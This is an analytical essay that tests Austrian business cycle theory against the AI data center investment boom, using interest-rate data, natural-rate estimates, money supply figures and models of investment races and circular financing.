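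Mises concedes much of this in *Human Action*. He wrote that a changing economy has no uniform interest rate, only a tendency toward one as businesses move money from less profitable lines to more profitable ones. His argument holds without one as long as new bank credit makes borrowing cheaper than it would otherwise have been. He therefore recommended watching the supply of bank-created money instead of the level of interest rates.

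That keeps the theory logically consistent but makes it harder to apply, because nobody can observe the interest rate that would have existed without the extra credit. Central banks publish estimates of a "neutral" rate, but that is the rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation, not the rate without the extra credit. Growth in bank credit is easier to measure, but it does not show how much the extra credit lowered borrowing costs or which projects depended on the lower costs.

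### Why would businesses keep making the same mistake?

Gordon Tullock argued in *Why the Austrians Are Wrong About Depressions* (1988) that if cheap credit always ends in a bust, businesses should learn to distrust it. Bryan Caplan made a similar objection in *Why I Am Not an Austrian Economist*. A developer who knows that rates will go back to 7 percent can use 7 percent to value the long project, whatever the bank charges today. On this view, the theory might explain the first boom but not why booms keep happening.

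The objection is awkward for Mises because he dismissed rival theories of the business cycle on the same ground, that they require all businesspeople to be short-sighted. In the 1940s, as Garrison recalls, the Austrian economist Ludwig Lachmann called expectations the Achilles' heel of Mises's account, and Mises acknowledged that he had made an implicit assumption about them.

Carilli and Dempster (2001), in *Expectations in Austrian Business Cycle Theory*, reply that a boom doesn't require businesses to be fooled. They model it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In a simple version, two cloud companies both expect a bust. If neither borrows to expand, each earns 5. If only one does, it takes the other's customers and earns 20 while the other loses 20. If both do, each loses 10. Borrowing leaves a company better off by 15 if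 its rival doesn't borrow and by 10 if its rival does. So both borrow and lose money, even though they expected the loss.

This is a good answer to Tullock and Caplan, but it weakens the case for blaming credit, because the same dilemma could arise between companies spending their own cash. *The AI investment race*, a paper published by the BIS, derives overinvestment from such a contest for a few dominant positions. Cheap credit would still matter if it raised the reward for expanding or let more companies compete, but it would be only part of the explanation.

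Other Austrian replies give credit a larger role. *Austrian Business Cycle Theory in Light of Rational Expectations* argues that only marginal businesses have to be wrong. This is plausible, because the businesses that expect cheap credit to last will want to borrow the most. *Austrian Trade Cycle Theory and Rationality* points out that rational people are not omniscient and that central banks change the money supply erratically. A developer may know that rates will rise but not whether they will rise in one year or six, and a long project's profit depends on the timing.

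Garrison questions the objection because the models that made expectations so important in economics often contain a single product, and in an economy with one product, no one can invest in the wrong kinds of capital. That is a fair criticism of those models, but unlike the replies based on uncertainty and rivalry, it doesn't explain why a developer would ignore a predictable rise in interest rates.

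### Why would moving workers cause mass unemployment?

Paul Krugman raised a different problem in *The Hangover Theory* (1998). During the boom, workers move from consumer industries to construction and heavy industry, and unemployment is low. During the bust, they have to move back. Krugman asked why the first move should bring prosperity and the second a slump. Investment spending falls in a bust, but if people spent the money on consumer goods instead, shops and restaurants would hire while builders laid workers off.

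Mises gave a partial answer. In the boom, employers attract workers quickly by offering higher pay. In the bust, many workers would have to take a pay cut, move or learn a different trade, so they wait for something better. Equipment is even less flexible. A factory built to supply data centers may be useless to a restaurant chain, and the factories that consumer businesses need do not exist yet. Businesses also hold cash while they wait for wages and prices to fall.

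These are reasonable explanations for unemployment, but they weaken the case for opposing all rescues. If businesses and households all try to hold more cash, spending falls everywhere, including at companies that invested wisely. Mises admitted that a credit shortage in a crisis hurts sound businesses as well as doomed ones. He considered this unavoidable and thought more credit would only start another boom. Krugman and other Keynesians would have the central bank supply the extra cash people want to hold, so that fewer sound businesses fail.

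The choice between them depends on whether a central bank can support overall spending without keeping the bad projects alive. In a data center bust, it might do this by lowering interest rates while letting individual developers go bankrupt. An Austrian would reply that the lower rates would cause the next malinvestment, perhaps in another industry.

### How Austrian writers apply the theory to AI

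Peter Earle makes the most careful Austrian case in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Misallocation*. He argues that AI is a real advance, but that businesses can still finance and build it in wildly uneconomic ways. Data centers fit the Austrian idea of a long chain of production because they require land, transformers, cooling equipment and specialized chips before anyone can sell a subscription. Earle blames the near-zero policy rate that the Federal Reserve held from March 2020 to March 2022. Rates are higher now, but he thinks the cheap money had already created the conditions for bad investment.

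Earle also describes how these investments could fail to fit together. Chips might lose their value faster than companies assume in their accounts, and grid connections might arrive years after the buildings that need them. Cheap rival models might push down the price of AI services. In Austrian terms, businesses would have bought complementary capital in the wrong proportions and at the wrong times. Earle concludes that AI "almost certainly" contains both real innovation and a large component of malinvestment.

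The argument is weakest on timing. The Federal Reserve started raising rates eight months before ChatGPT's release, and most of the spending came later still. Near-zero rates could have left companies with cheap long-term debt and investors more willing to wait for profits, but Earle does not trace the money from 2021 to the data centers of 2026. Delayed grid connections and falling prices for AI services could hurt the boom even if companies had paid for it entirely in cash.

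Smith, in *The Real Threat Is Artificial Credit, Not Artificial Intelligence*, is more confident that money is to blame. Smith lists four warning signs of malinvestment:

- AI start-ups took close to half of global start-up funding in 2025, up from 34 percent in 2024.
- Investors value AI companies on future profits instead of present ones.
- Companies are building data centers before they have proven demand.
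- Energy companies are investing on the strength of forecasts for AI.

All four would also appear in an ordinary speculative boom, or in a sensible bet on a technology about to pay off, so none of them shows that credit was too cheap. As monetary evidence, Smith cites the Federal Reserve's long periods of near-zero rates and its balance sheet, which is still 59 percent larger than before the pandemic. But that balance sheet has been shrinking since April 2022, during the same years in which AI spending took off.

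Mises Wire's *The Next Economic Downturn Will Be Here Soon Enough* offers a more direct link to bank credit. Banks have lent more than $1.7 trillion to other lenders, including private credit funds, partly because bank regulations make such loans attractive. If a bank creates a deposit for a fund and the fund lends it to a data center developer, the developer is using new bank money even though it never dealt with a bank. But the $1.7 trillion also includes loans to mortgage companies, car lenders and many others, so it does not show how much reached AI.

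The same article explains why booms so often involve new technology. Investors try to avoid whatever hurt them last time, so cheap credit flows to industries where they have had no bad experience. This is another possible answer to Tullock and Caplan, since people can learn from a housing bust and still misjudge data centers.

Property and Freedom Society's *The Data Center Bubble* (2026) also predicts a collapse. It starts with land, the earliest stage of production, and reports that sales of American sites for data centers reached about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 141 percent from a year earlier. But the society's *The False Boom* (2026) says nobody knows yet whether the data centers are real capital formation or malinvestment.

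### What the theory predicts for this boom

Mises would have objected to calling these predictions tests, because he believed that economists derive the theory by reasoning and that interest-rate data "can neither verify nor falsify what economics teaches". But even someone who accepts the theory needs evidence to decide whether it describes a particular boom.

The theory's most important prediction about the AI boom is that banks created much of the money that funded it. Bank credit should have grown faster than saving, and the new loans should have reached AI companies directly or through funds. If the money came mainly from profits and from savers who bought bonds, the boom may still be a mistake, but not the kind Mises described. The evidence should also include loan terms, because banks can make credit cheaper by lending to weaker borrowers at the same rate.

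Cheap credit should also help other long-lived investments. When the interest rate falls from 7 to 4 percent, a building that earns the same income every year for 30 years gains about 39 percent in value, while a chip that earns the same income every year for six years gains only about 10 percent. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If low rates were driving the boom, housing and other buildings should be booming at least as much. An AI boom alongside weak housing construction would suggest that investors were drawn to something about AI itself.

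An Austrian economist could reply that the life of one chip is the wrong measure. AI companies are spending on research and models that may not earn much for years, and the value of income that arrives later is more sensitive to interest rates. This is true of the AI labs, but less so of a cloud company that rents out its chips as soon as it installs them.

Third, the theory predicts that in a credit-driven boom, households try to consume more while businesses try to invest more, so the cost of labor, power equipment and other inputs rises faster than the price of what businesses sell. In a sustainable boom, households save more and consume less, which frees resources for investment. Shortages that spread well beyond the AI industry without a rise in household saving would be stronger evidence of an Austrian boom. Shortages of transformers or electricians alone would prove little, because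 any sudden rush to build would cause them.

Finally, if the theory is right, the bust should begin when lending slows or interest rates rise, and projects should then run out of money even if people are using more AI than before. Other explanations would better fit a bust that began with disappointing AI sales while credit was still cheap and plentiful. The theory doesn't predict when the bust will come, as the Mises Wire article on the next downturn acknowledges, so several more years of growth would not refute it unless bank credit had stopped expanding in the meantime.

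## Did cheap credit cause this boom?

Most of the spending on AI data centers came after borrowing stopped being cheap. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began raising its policy rate, the overnight rate that guides other American interest rates. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose while that rate was near zero but stalled in 2023. It has since grown about fivefold, while inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates have climbed to levels last seen in 2008.

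The table below combines company accounts with Treasury and Federal Reserve data. The real yield is what a ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bond pays above inflation. The spread is the extra yield that companies with good credit ratings pay over the government, as measured by ICE BofA's index. Money is M2, which consists mainly of cash, bank deposits and retail money market funds. Rates are for the end of each year.

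| | Capex of the five hyperscalers | Policy rate | Ten-year yield | Ten-year real yield | Spread (points) | Money growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | 0–0.25% | 0.9% | −1.1% | 1.0 | 25% |
| 2021 | About $130 billion | 0–0.25% | 1.5% | −1.0% | 1.0 | 12% |
| 2022 | About $160 billion | 4.25–4.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.4 | −1% |
| 2023 | About $155 billion | 5.25–5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 1.0 | −2% |
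| 2024 | About $240 billion | 4.25–4.5% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.8 | 4% |
| 2025 | Over $400 billion | 3.5–3.75% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 0.8 | 4–5% |
| Early December 2026 | Over $800 billion (full-year forecast) | 3.75–4% | Just over 5% | 2.95% | Very low (July) | – |

The Federal Reserve raised rates by a quarter point in September 2026, its first increase since 2023 (CBS News, *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*). All 12 voting officials backed it. In October they left the rate unchanged, though two wanted another increase (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Holds Target Range at 3.75% to 4% in 10-2 Vote*, 2026). The ten-year Treasury yield had already been above 5 percent before it slipped to 4.84 percent in early November. It reached 5.12 percent on November 16 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026), then dipped again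 before returning above 5 percent on December 1 (Once, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, 2026). The latest real yield on ten-year Treasuries is 2.95 percent (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary and inflation-protected bonds and found that most of the rise in yields between late February and September was in real yields rather than compensation for inflation. Borrowing has therefore become more expensive even for a company whose prices keep up with inflation.

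Spreads fell slightly, but government rates rose much more. At the end of 2021 a company with a good credit rating could borrow for ten years at roughly 2.5 percent, the government's 1.5 percent plus a 1-point spread to compensate lenders for risk. Four years later it paid about 5 percent because the government's rate had almost tripled.

The hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 through 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to figures Earle cites. They borrowed much more when money cost about 5 percent than when it was nearly free, which is awkward for Earle's argument that near-zero rates are to blame.

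An Austrian economist can answer that 5 percent is still too low if borrowers would have paid 7 percent without the extra bank credit. High rates alone therefore don't rule out cheap credit, and they need to be compared with estimates of the natural rate.

### Was the policy rate below the natural rate?

Austrian writers often use estimates of the neutral rate, which most economists also call the natural rate, as a stand-in for Mises's natural rate. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, by Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), reviews estimates from surveys, economic models and bond-market measures. Most show a rise of about 1 percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. The paper's four bond-market models show similar rises, but their estimates of the level differ by about a percentage point.

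Two estimates give a reasonable range for the natural rate of interest. Federal Reserve officials' long-run forecasts at the end of 2025 implied a rate of about 1 percent. A New York Fed model that Earle cites put the short-run rate at around 2 percent for 2026.

The policy rate has to be adjusted for inflation before it can be compared with these. In July 2026 the midpoint of the Federal Reserve's target range was about 3.6 percent. The inflation figures below cover the year to May and come from the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

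| Inflation measure | Inflation | Real policy rate | Gap if the natural rate is 1% | Gap if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | 4.1% | −0.5% | 1.5 points too low | 2.5 points too low |
| Without energy and most food | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.8 too low | 1.8 too low |
| The Federal Reserve's long-run target | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.6 too high | 0.4 too low |

The policy rate was too low by five of the six comparisons, and September's increase narrowed those gaps by only a quarter of a point. Three officials had already voted in July to raise the rate. This is better evidence for the Austrian view than anything in the first table.

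Still, low policy rates are a poor explanation for the start of the boom, because money was tight when it began. At the end of 2023, the policy rate was about 5.4 percent and inflation excluding food and energy was about 3 percent, so the real rate was about 2.4 percent, above both estimates. Money has become looser as the boom has grown, so low policy rates may be prolonging it.

The overnight rate also matters less to a developer than the cost of a long loan. The ten-year real yield, at 2.95 percent, is well above both estimates of the natural rate. The comparison is imperfect because long-term yields include a term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money. *Treasury rushes into bond market* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Treasury intervened in the bond market in August, which may also have held yields down a little.

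### Does AI itself raise the natural rate?

If AI raised the natural rate from 1 to 2 percent, a policy rate that had been right would become a percentage point too low even if the Federal Reserve left it unchanged. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, thinks AI probably does raise the natural rate, because businesses want more capital to exploit the technology and households that expect higher wages save less. He has modestly raised his own estimate for this reason. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, adds that the rise would be permanent only if AI keeps growth higher. A one-time jump in productive capacity would raise the natural rate only during the transition. In a model by Wachter and Wachter, the risk-free interest rate rises by about half a percentage point.

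By contrast, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh and former governor Stephen Miran expect AI to cut production costs so much that the Federal Reserve can keep rates lower without causing inflation. Connolly (2026), in the magazine *The International Economy*, objects that demand for capital comes first, because companies have to build the data centers before anyone benefits from the extra productivity.

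Bond prices give Warsh and Miran some support. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around 26 dates when AI labs released major models, though the estimates rose by about 1.2 points overall from their lows in 2020 and 2021. PIMCO tracked the real interest rate that investors expected five to ten years ahead. Since January 2023, that rate fell by a total of about 1 point on 43 model release days and rose by about 2 points on all other days.

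PIMCO suggests that new AI models make people worry about their jobs and save more, or make investors expect more tax revenue and safer government debt. Christensen and Rudebusch found no signs of such explanations in saving rates or surveys of inflation forecasts. PIMCO also estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium.

These studies measure only what surprised investors on a few dozen days, and most of the results in Christensen and Rudebusch's paper are only weakly significant. The choice of dates may also matter, because investors learn what AI can do from model releases but learn how much the industry wants to borrow when the hyperscalers announce their capex. A fair test of Barr's argument would include the days of those announcements.

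### How much of the money was new?

Austrian theory concerns credit that banks create, but much of the borrowing for AI is not bank-created credit. PIMCO's funds, for example, bought their Hyperion bonds with savers' money. Profits that a company reinvests also count as saving, because its shareholders have gone without a dividend.

Loan repayments destroy deposits, so growth in the money supply roughly shows how much money banks are adding on net. M2 grew by about 40 percent over 2020 and 2021, shrank in 2022 and 2023, and then grew at about the same pace as the economy. The Federal Reserve was buying Treasury bills again by July 2026 to keep enough reserves in the banking system. This adds some money, but far less than in 2020.

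Most of the funding before 2026 therefore probably came from existing savings. The hyperscalers paid for most of their 2025 capex out of operating cash flow, and bond markets supplied much of the rest. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies worldwide sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Credit was easy to get in general, but bond sales by all other nonfinancial companies rose by only about 36 percent over the same two years.

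Some of this money may still come from banks. Moody's put American banks' loans to private credit providers at nearly $300 billion in mid-2025. AI companies account for almost 8 percent of private credit lending. If they received the same share of the bank money, they got about $24 billion, equal to 6 percent of what the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

The true amount could be much higher. Banks also lend directly to data center projects and buy bonds themselves. Hedge funds borrow from banks' brokerage arms to buy shares and bonds, and by July 2026 this borrowing was at a record. In November the Federal Reserve put banks' total exposure to AI at nearly $1 trillion. But exposure is broader than lending because it can include undrawn credit lines, which have not created any money.

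Bank credit may also matter more now than it did at the start. In the Federal Reserve's July survey, more banks reported easing their lending standards than tightening them, for the fourth quarter in a row. Standards for business loans were easier than their historical median. A few officials noted that regional banks and nonbank lenders were financing a growing share of AI capex. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) criticizes the missing data on who is financing the boom. To fill that gap, regulators would need to trace bank loans through the funds and SPVs that received them and subtract repayments.

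### How much does the interest rate matter to a campus?

Even if banks had pushed interest rates well below their proper level, the effect on a data center would be fairly small. Suppose that on the 200 MW campus described earlier, the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 30. The owner has to earn enough each year to repay the cost with interest over the asset's life:

yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

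Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years.

| | Cost | Yearly charge at 4% | Yearly charge at 7% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment (5 years) | $5.6 billion | $1.26 billion | $1.37 billion | 9% |
| Buildings and power (30 years) | $2.6 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.21 billion | 39% |
| Whole campus | $8.2 billion | $1.41 billion | $1.58 billion | 12% |

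Interest rates barely affect the yearly charge for the chips, because the owner has to recover a fifth of their cost, $1.12 billion, every year whatever the rate, and interest adds little to that. A building's owner can spread the cost over 30 years, so interest makes up much more of the yearly charge.

With 84,000 chips running all year, the extra 3 points of interest would raise the capital cost of each chip from about $1.91 to $2.14 an hour, not counting electricity and staff. If customers used the chips 80 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, the capital cost per hour of use would rise by much the same amount. Finding customers therefore matters at least as much to a developer as the interest rate.

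A 12 percent difference in cost still decides whether some projects are profitable. A developer who expects to earn 10 percent more than the capital charge at 4 percent interest would lose money at 7 percent. But a 12 percent saving from cheap credit could not plausibly explain a fivefold increase in spending, especially when interest rates were rising for much of that time.

By the same logic, cheap credit should help housing more than AI campuses. In 2020 and 2021 the money went roughly where Austrian theory would predict, and American house prices rose by more than 40 percent between early 2020 and mid-2022. The AI boom looks different. In July 2026 mortgage lending for home purchases was depressed and credit was somewhat tight for many small businesses, while officials noted that growth in business investment was still concentrated in AI.

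### Are households competing with the builders?

The evidence better supports the theory's prediction that households and businesses will compete for resources and push up prices. Consumer spending strengthened in the summer of 2026, partly because rising share prices had made wealthier households richer. Federal Reserve officials reported large wage increases for electricians, machinists and engineers, and higher prices for chips and steel. Smartphones, computer equipment and electricity were also becoming more expensive for consumers.

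It is harder to tell how much of this came from the AI boom. Federal Reserve staff attributed high inflation partly to AI demand and partly to tariffs and the conflict in the Middle East, which had raised energy prices. Several Fed officials thought AI had affected the prices of only a few kinds of consumer goods, while several others thought it was already raising demand across the economy. Foreign savings also complicate the test. Foreigners were buying American assets, especially shares, and their money can pay for investment even if American households save no more than before.

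Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributes the high interest rates to the boom itself. On this account, investors expect such large returns from AI that they keep financing it despite the cost, and the government has to pay more to compete for funds. Austrian theory also predicts rising rates late in a boom, so high rates in 2026 fit both explanations. They differ on whether low rates started the boom, and spending took off in 2024, when real yields had already been well above zero for two years.

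The last prediction, that higher rates or scarcer lending will end the boom, remains open. By July 2026 investors were charging hyperscalers a growing premium over what other highly rated borrowers paid, and lending by private credit funds had slowed. Capex still reached a record in the third quarter.

### Delayed effects, cheap shares and expected rescues

Earle gives the best Austrian reply on timing, arguing that the cheap money of 2020 and 2021 had delayed effects. Investors who made large gains in those years could later put that money into AI funds, and long projects take time to plan.

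The size of the money supply makes a large leftover from the 2020 monetary expansion unlikely. M2 rose from about 70 percent of GDP at the end of 2019 to almost 90 percent in 2020, then fell to about 71 percent by late 2025 as prices and output caught up. An Austrian economist could reply that the total is the wrong measure, because whoever receives new money first can commit it before prices rise. To test this, researchers could check whether companies and venture funds that raised the most cheap money in 2020 and 2021 later put more into AI than similar ones that didn't. The answer is probably no for the hyperscalers, because their bond sales from 2020 through 2024 totaled only about $140 billion, much less than their capex in 2025 alone.

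A second reply is that shares, rather than loans, were too cheap a source of money. When investors pay high prices for shares, an AI lab can raise billions while giving up little of the company, and a hyperscaler can spend its profits on chips without upsetting shareholders. Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, reported that Federal Reserve staff also saw share prices as the bigger concern in January. By July, the extra return that shares appeared to offer over bonds, based on forecast profits, was the lowest in recent history outside the dot-com bubble.

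This measure falls when investors expect profits to grow quickly, so a low reading can mean either optimism or mispricing. Money raised by selling shares counts as saving unless the buyers borrowed it from banks. The reply would be stronger if investors bought AI shares largely with borrowed money, and if those shares fell more after rate increases than after bad news about AI. So far the shares have stayed expensive even though real yields have risen 4 percentage points since 2021, which suggests that expectations about AI matter more than interest rates.

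Austrians also argue that lenders charge too little because they expect the government or the Federal Reserve to rescue them. This could happen even at high interest rates, and central banks have given investors reason to expect help since 2008. If so, debt from companies considered too important to fail should have unusually low yields for its risk, and those yields should jump when officials rule out a rescue. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled one out in November 2025 when he said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Comparing AI bond yields just before and after his statement would be a useful test, as long as investors believed him.

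Lenders do not seem to expect every borrower to be rescued, since they demanded much higher yields from CoreWeave in October 2026 and on the part of the Anthropic chip deal that Broadcom did not backstop. Expectations of a rescue may still be lowering rates for the largest companies, but their cash flow and credit ratings would explain much of that discount.

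## What other explanations do economists give?

The hyperscalers' capital spending rose sharply when borrowing was already expensive, so cheap credit can explain at most part of the boom. A company might borrow at 5 percent because it expects to earn 20 percent, or because it fears that a rival will build first. Its lenders might have become less careful after several good years. Managers and investors might also expect too much from AI. More than one of these explanations can be right.

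### A reasonable bet can still lose money

The finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that share prices can soar and then collapse during a technological revolution even if investors make no mistakes. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), they pointed out that uncertainty about a company's growth can make its shares more valuable.

Suppose a company will pay $1 per share next year, the payment will grow at a constant rate after that, and investors want a return of 10 percent. One share is then worth:

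value = $1 / (0.10 − growth rate)

If growth is certain to be 6 percent, the share is worth $25. If growth is equally likely to be 4 or 8 percent, the average is still 6 percent, but the share would be worth $16.67 at 4 percent and $50 at 8 percent. Those values average $33.33, so uncertainty raises the price by a third. If investors later learn that growth will be 4 percent, the price will fall by half, even though $33.33 was fair given what they knew before.

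In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi explained why prices can also fall when the technology succeeds. While few companies depend on a new technology, an investor who owns many different shares would lose little if it failed. Once the whole economy depends on it, owning other shares offers less protection, so investors want a higher return. If they want 12 percent instead of 10, the share with 6 percent growth drops from $25 to $16.67. Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns that fit this account in American railroads before the Civil War and in internet companies around 2000. In their model, nobody can identify the peak until it has passed.

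AI companies now make up so much of the stock market that few investors could avoid losses if those companies failed. On this theory, investors should be demanding more compensation for risk. Instead, the BIS found in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) that compensation for risk on the largest American shares had shrunk markedly since the pandemic, and took this as a sign of complacency. If Pástor and Veronesi are right about how technological revolutions unfold, investors may still come to demand more compensation, and AI shares could fall even if the technology keeps improving.

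### What would companies have to believe?

Pástor and Veronesi mainly explain share prices. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from capex the beliefs that would justify it.

Some economists assume that companies buy equipment until the last dollar they spend only just pays for itself. In their model, a company whose technology becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and the $155 billion only replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion of equipment.

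Wachter and Wachter put the companies' capex for 2024 through 2027 at $2,452 billion, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. They then look for the jump in productivity, m, that would make this the right amount to spend:

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452

The 0.25 is the cost of replacing equipment that wears out in the first year, $155 billion. The (m − 1) is the cost of enlarging the stock of equipment, about $1,050 billion. The last term is the cost of replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, about $1,250 billion. Solving for m gives 2.7, so the companies are investing as if AI had made their equipment and staff 2.7 times as productive. If capex in 2027 only matched the $755 billion that the paper uses for 2026, m would still be 2.4.

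The same model can also be used to check the Austrian explanation. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15 percent return on AI equipment. By their formula, cutting that to 12 percent would make companies want only about 12 percent more equipment. For them to want 2.7 times as much without better technology, the required return would have to fall to about minus 4 percent. Other assumptions about how quickly extra equipment becomes less useful would change these numbers, but cheap credit would need an implausibly large effect to produce that increase alone.

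The paper's forecasts are less convincing than this calculation. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of 2029 and 2030. Their forecasts of extra economic growth by 2030 range from 5 percentage points with no further jump to 58 with two, though the paper's introduction puts the top figure at about 40. They chose 50 percent because it is the most uncertain assumption possible, so the range illustrates how much depends on future breakthroughs but is little evidence of how likely they are.

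For the years after 2030, they use stock prices to infer a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump. Investors receive dividends of about 1 percent and, by assumption, want a real return of 8 percent, so they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives roughly that growth. But if share prices are too high, this method overestimates the probability of progress.

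The capex calculation has a similar limit because it measures what managers seem to believe, and managers can be wrong. Daron Acemoglu, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, estimates that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI industry's output would have to reach about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which can soon be checked against revenue data.

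Wachter and Wachter also considered whether a race between the companies could explain the spending. They repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and found implied jumps from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This doesn't rule out a race, because Oracle might expect to sell six times as much by taking customers from Amazon, while Amazon expects to keep them.

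### Five companies competing for one prize

Economists use contests to study this kind of rivalry. Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize V, the profits from dominating AI before subtracting the cost of the data centers. Each company's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. If a company spends x and all of them together spend X, its profit is:

profit = V × x/X − x

An extra dollar of spending raises the company's share by (X − x)/X². It keeps spending until that extra share is worth exactly a dollar, so V(X − x)/X² = 1. Equal companies each spend X/n. Substituting that for x gives:

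total spending = V(n − 1)/n

| Companies | Total spending, as a share of the prize | Profit of each company, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% |

If the prize is $1 trillion, each of five companies spends $160 billion to win $200 billion and keeps $40 billion. If they agreed to spend only $10 billion each, each would keep $190 billion. But they face the same prisoner's dilemma that Carilli and Dempster described, because a company that broke the agreement and spent $60 billion would take 60 percent of the prize and keep $540 billion.

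The result could also explain why high interest rates haven't stopped the boom. If higher rates made every data center 12 percent more expensive, the five companies would still spend $800 billion but get fewer data centers. But a race alone doesn't explain why spending grew fivefold. The companies must also have come to believe that the prize was much larger, as they might have after ChatGPT's release.

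The example overstates the waste because the prize in it is fixed. In practice, some of the spending improves AI or serves more customers, which makes the prize bigger.

### The BIS model of the race

In *The AI investment race*, the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul models a more realistic contest, in which companies compete for a few dominant positions and must choose how much to build before they know how productive AI will be. A company that commits early gains a head start but gives up the chance to wait for better evidence. Because its rivals face the same choice, they can all end up committing too early, which makes a bust more likely.

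Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, companies invest about 1.5 times the amount that would be best for society. This rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy only a little more when prices fall.

Elasticity matters because a company that adds capacity also pushes down the price its rivals receive. Suppose the industry expands its computing capacity by 10 percent. If a 1 percent price cut brings in about 2 percent more business, the price has to fall by about 5 percent to fill the new capacity, and industry revenue still rises by 5 percent. If it brings in only 0.5 percent more, the price has to fall by about 17 percent and revenue drops by 9 percent. A company may still add capacity in that case, because its rivals bear most of the loss.

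The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. As a rough illustration, if that were 1.5 times the efficient amount, about $490 billion would be worth spending and $240 billion would be excess. If it were three times the efficient amount, the model's pessimistic estimate, about $490 billion would be excess, but $240 billion would still be worth spending.

Debt makes the bust worse by forcing sales. Suppose two companies each own racks worth $10 billion, but one has $5 billion of debt and the other has $9 billion. If disappointing AI revenue cuts the racks' value to $8 billion, the second company owes more than its racks are worth, and its lenders may sell them. The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which have the same revenue problem and may pay only $4 billion. At that price, the first company also owes more than its racks are worth. In the model, these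 losses grow with the amount of debt. The prices in this example are hypothetical, not estimates of what used AI equipment would sell for.

In its annual report, the BIS used the model to compare a future in which AI earns its expected revenue with one in which productivity is half as high and some financing disappears. It varied total capital spending from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2025 through 2030. The more the companies spent, the less the industry had left after paying for its investment and debt, and in the bad scenarios it could lose money.

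The model's main weakness is its assumption that a few winners will take most of the profits. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that Chinese companies with state support can undercut any Western company that needs a return for its investors. If so, the winners may earn no lasting profits. That would make the race even more wasteful, provided the companies still expected those profits.

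It's also hard to tell whether companies are racing each other or responding to the same good news. All five hyperscalers plan to spend more than twice as much on capex in 2026 as they did in 2024, which fits both explanations. Better evidence of a race would be companies raising their plans just after a rival does, without any sign of stronger demand. Underinvestment is also possible, since companies with few competitors sometimes build less than society would like in order to keep prices high.

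### Suppliers that fund their own customers

The BIS model also includes circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In the AI industry, the supplier is usually a chipmaker or hyperscaler that buys shares in an AI lab or neocloud, which agrees to buy its chips or computing power for several years.

For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit, but it has $4 billion less cash than before and now owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. In effect, it has traded chips for shares. That may be a good trade, and suppliers often know more about a customer's prospects than a bank does. But if the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer.

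*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the same loop between cloud companies and labs. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Each lab spends much of the investment on its backers' cloud services. The rising cost of training then helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round, so the backers gain on their shares as well as their computing sales. The labs also earn money from subscribers outside the loop. Without any outside income, the arrangement would be worrying.

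The BIS concluded that these deals account for a sizeable share of the industry's financing and future revenue. Companies usually disclose the terms poorly, and they might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Press and analyst reports give totals above $800 billion, and as high as $1.15 trillion. *Memory Scarcity* warns that these figures mix signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent, which companies can abandon more easily.

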